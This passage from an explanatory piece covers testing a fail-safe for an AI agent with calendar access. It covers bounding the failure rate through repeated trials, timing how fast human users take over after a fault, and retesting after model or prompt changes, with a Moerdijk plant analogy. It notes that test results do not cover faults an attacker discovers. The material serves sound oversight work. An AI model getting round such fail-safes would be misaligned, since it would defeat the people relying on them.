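Repeated tests can put an upper bound on the fail-safe's failure rate. If it works in all 300 of 300 independent trials, the team can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because a mechanism that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. These figures apply only to the kinds of faults the team tried, so they don't cover an attacker who finds a new one.

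The people who have to take over need testing as well. The team could trigger a fault without warning during a trial and measure how long users take to notice it, understand the alert and act. If the slowest tenth need five minutes, a two-minute hold won't protect them. The restart also needs testing, including with the original fault still present.

The results no longer apply once the system changes. At Moerdijk, the supplier hadn't explicitly told the plant about the new catalyst formula that made the 1977 test results obsolete. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can be in the same position if the developer updates the model. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. For a fail-safe, the team should rerun the 24 tests before the changed agent gets access to a real calendar.
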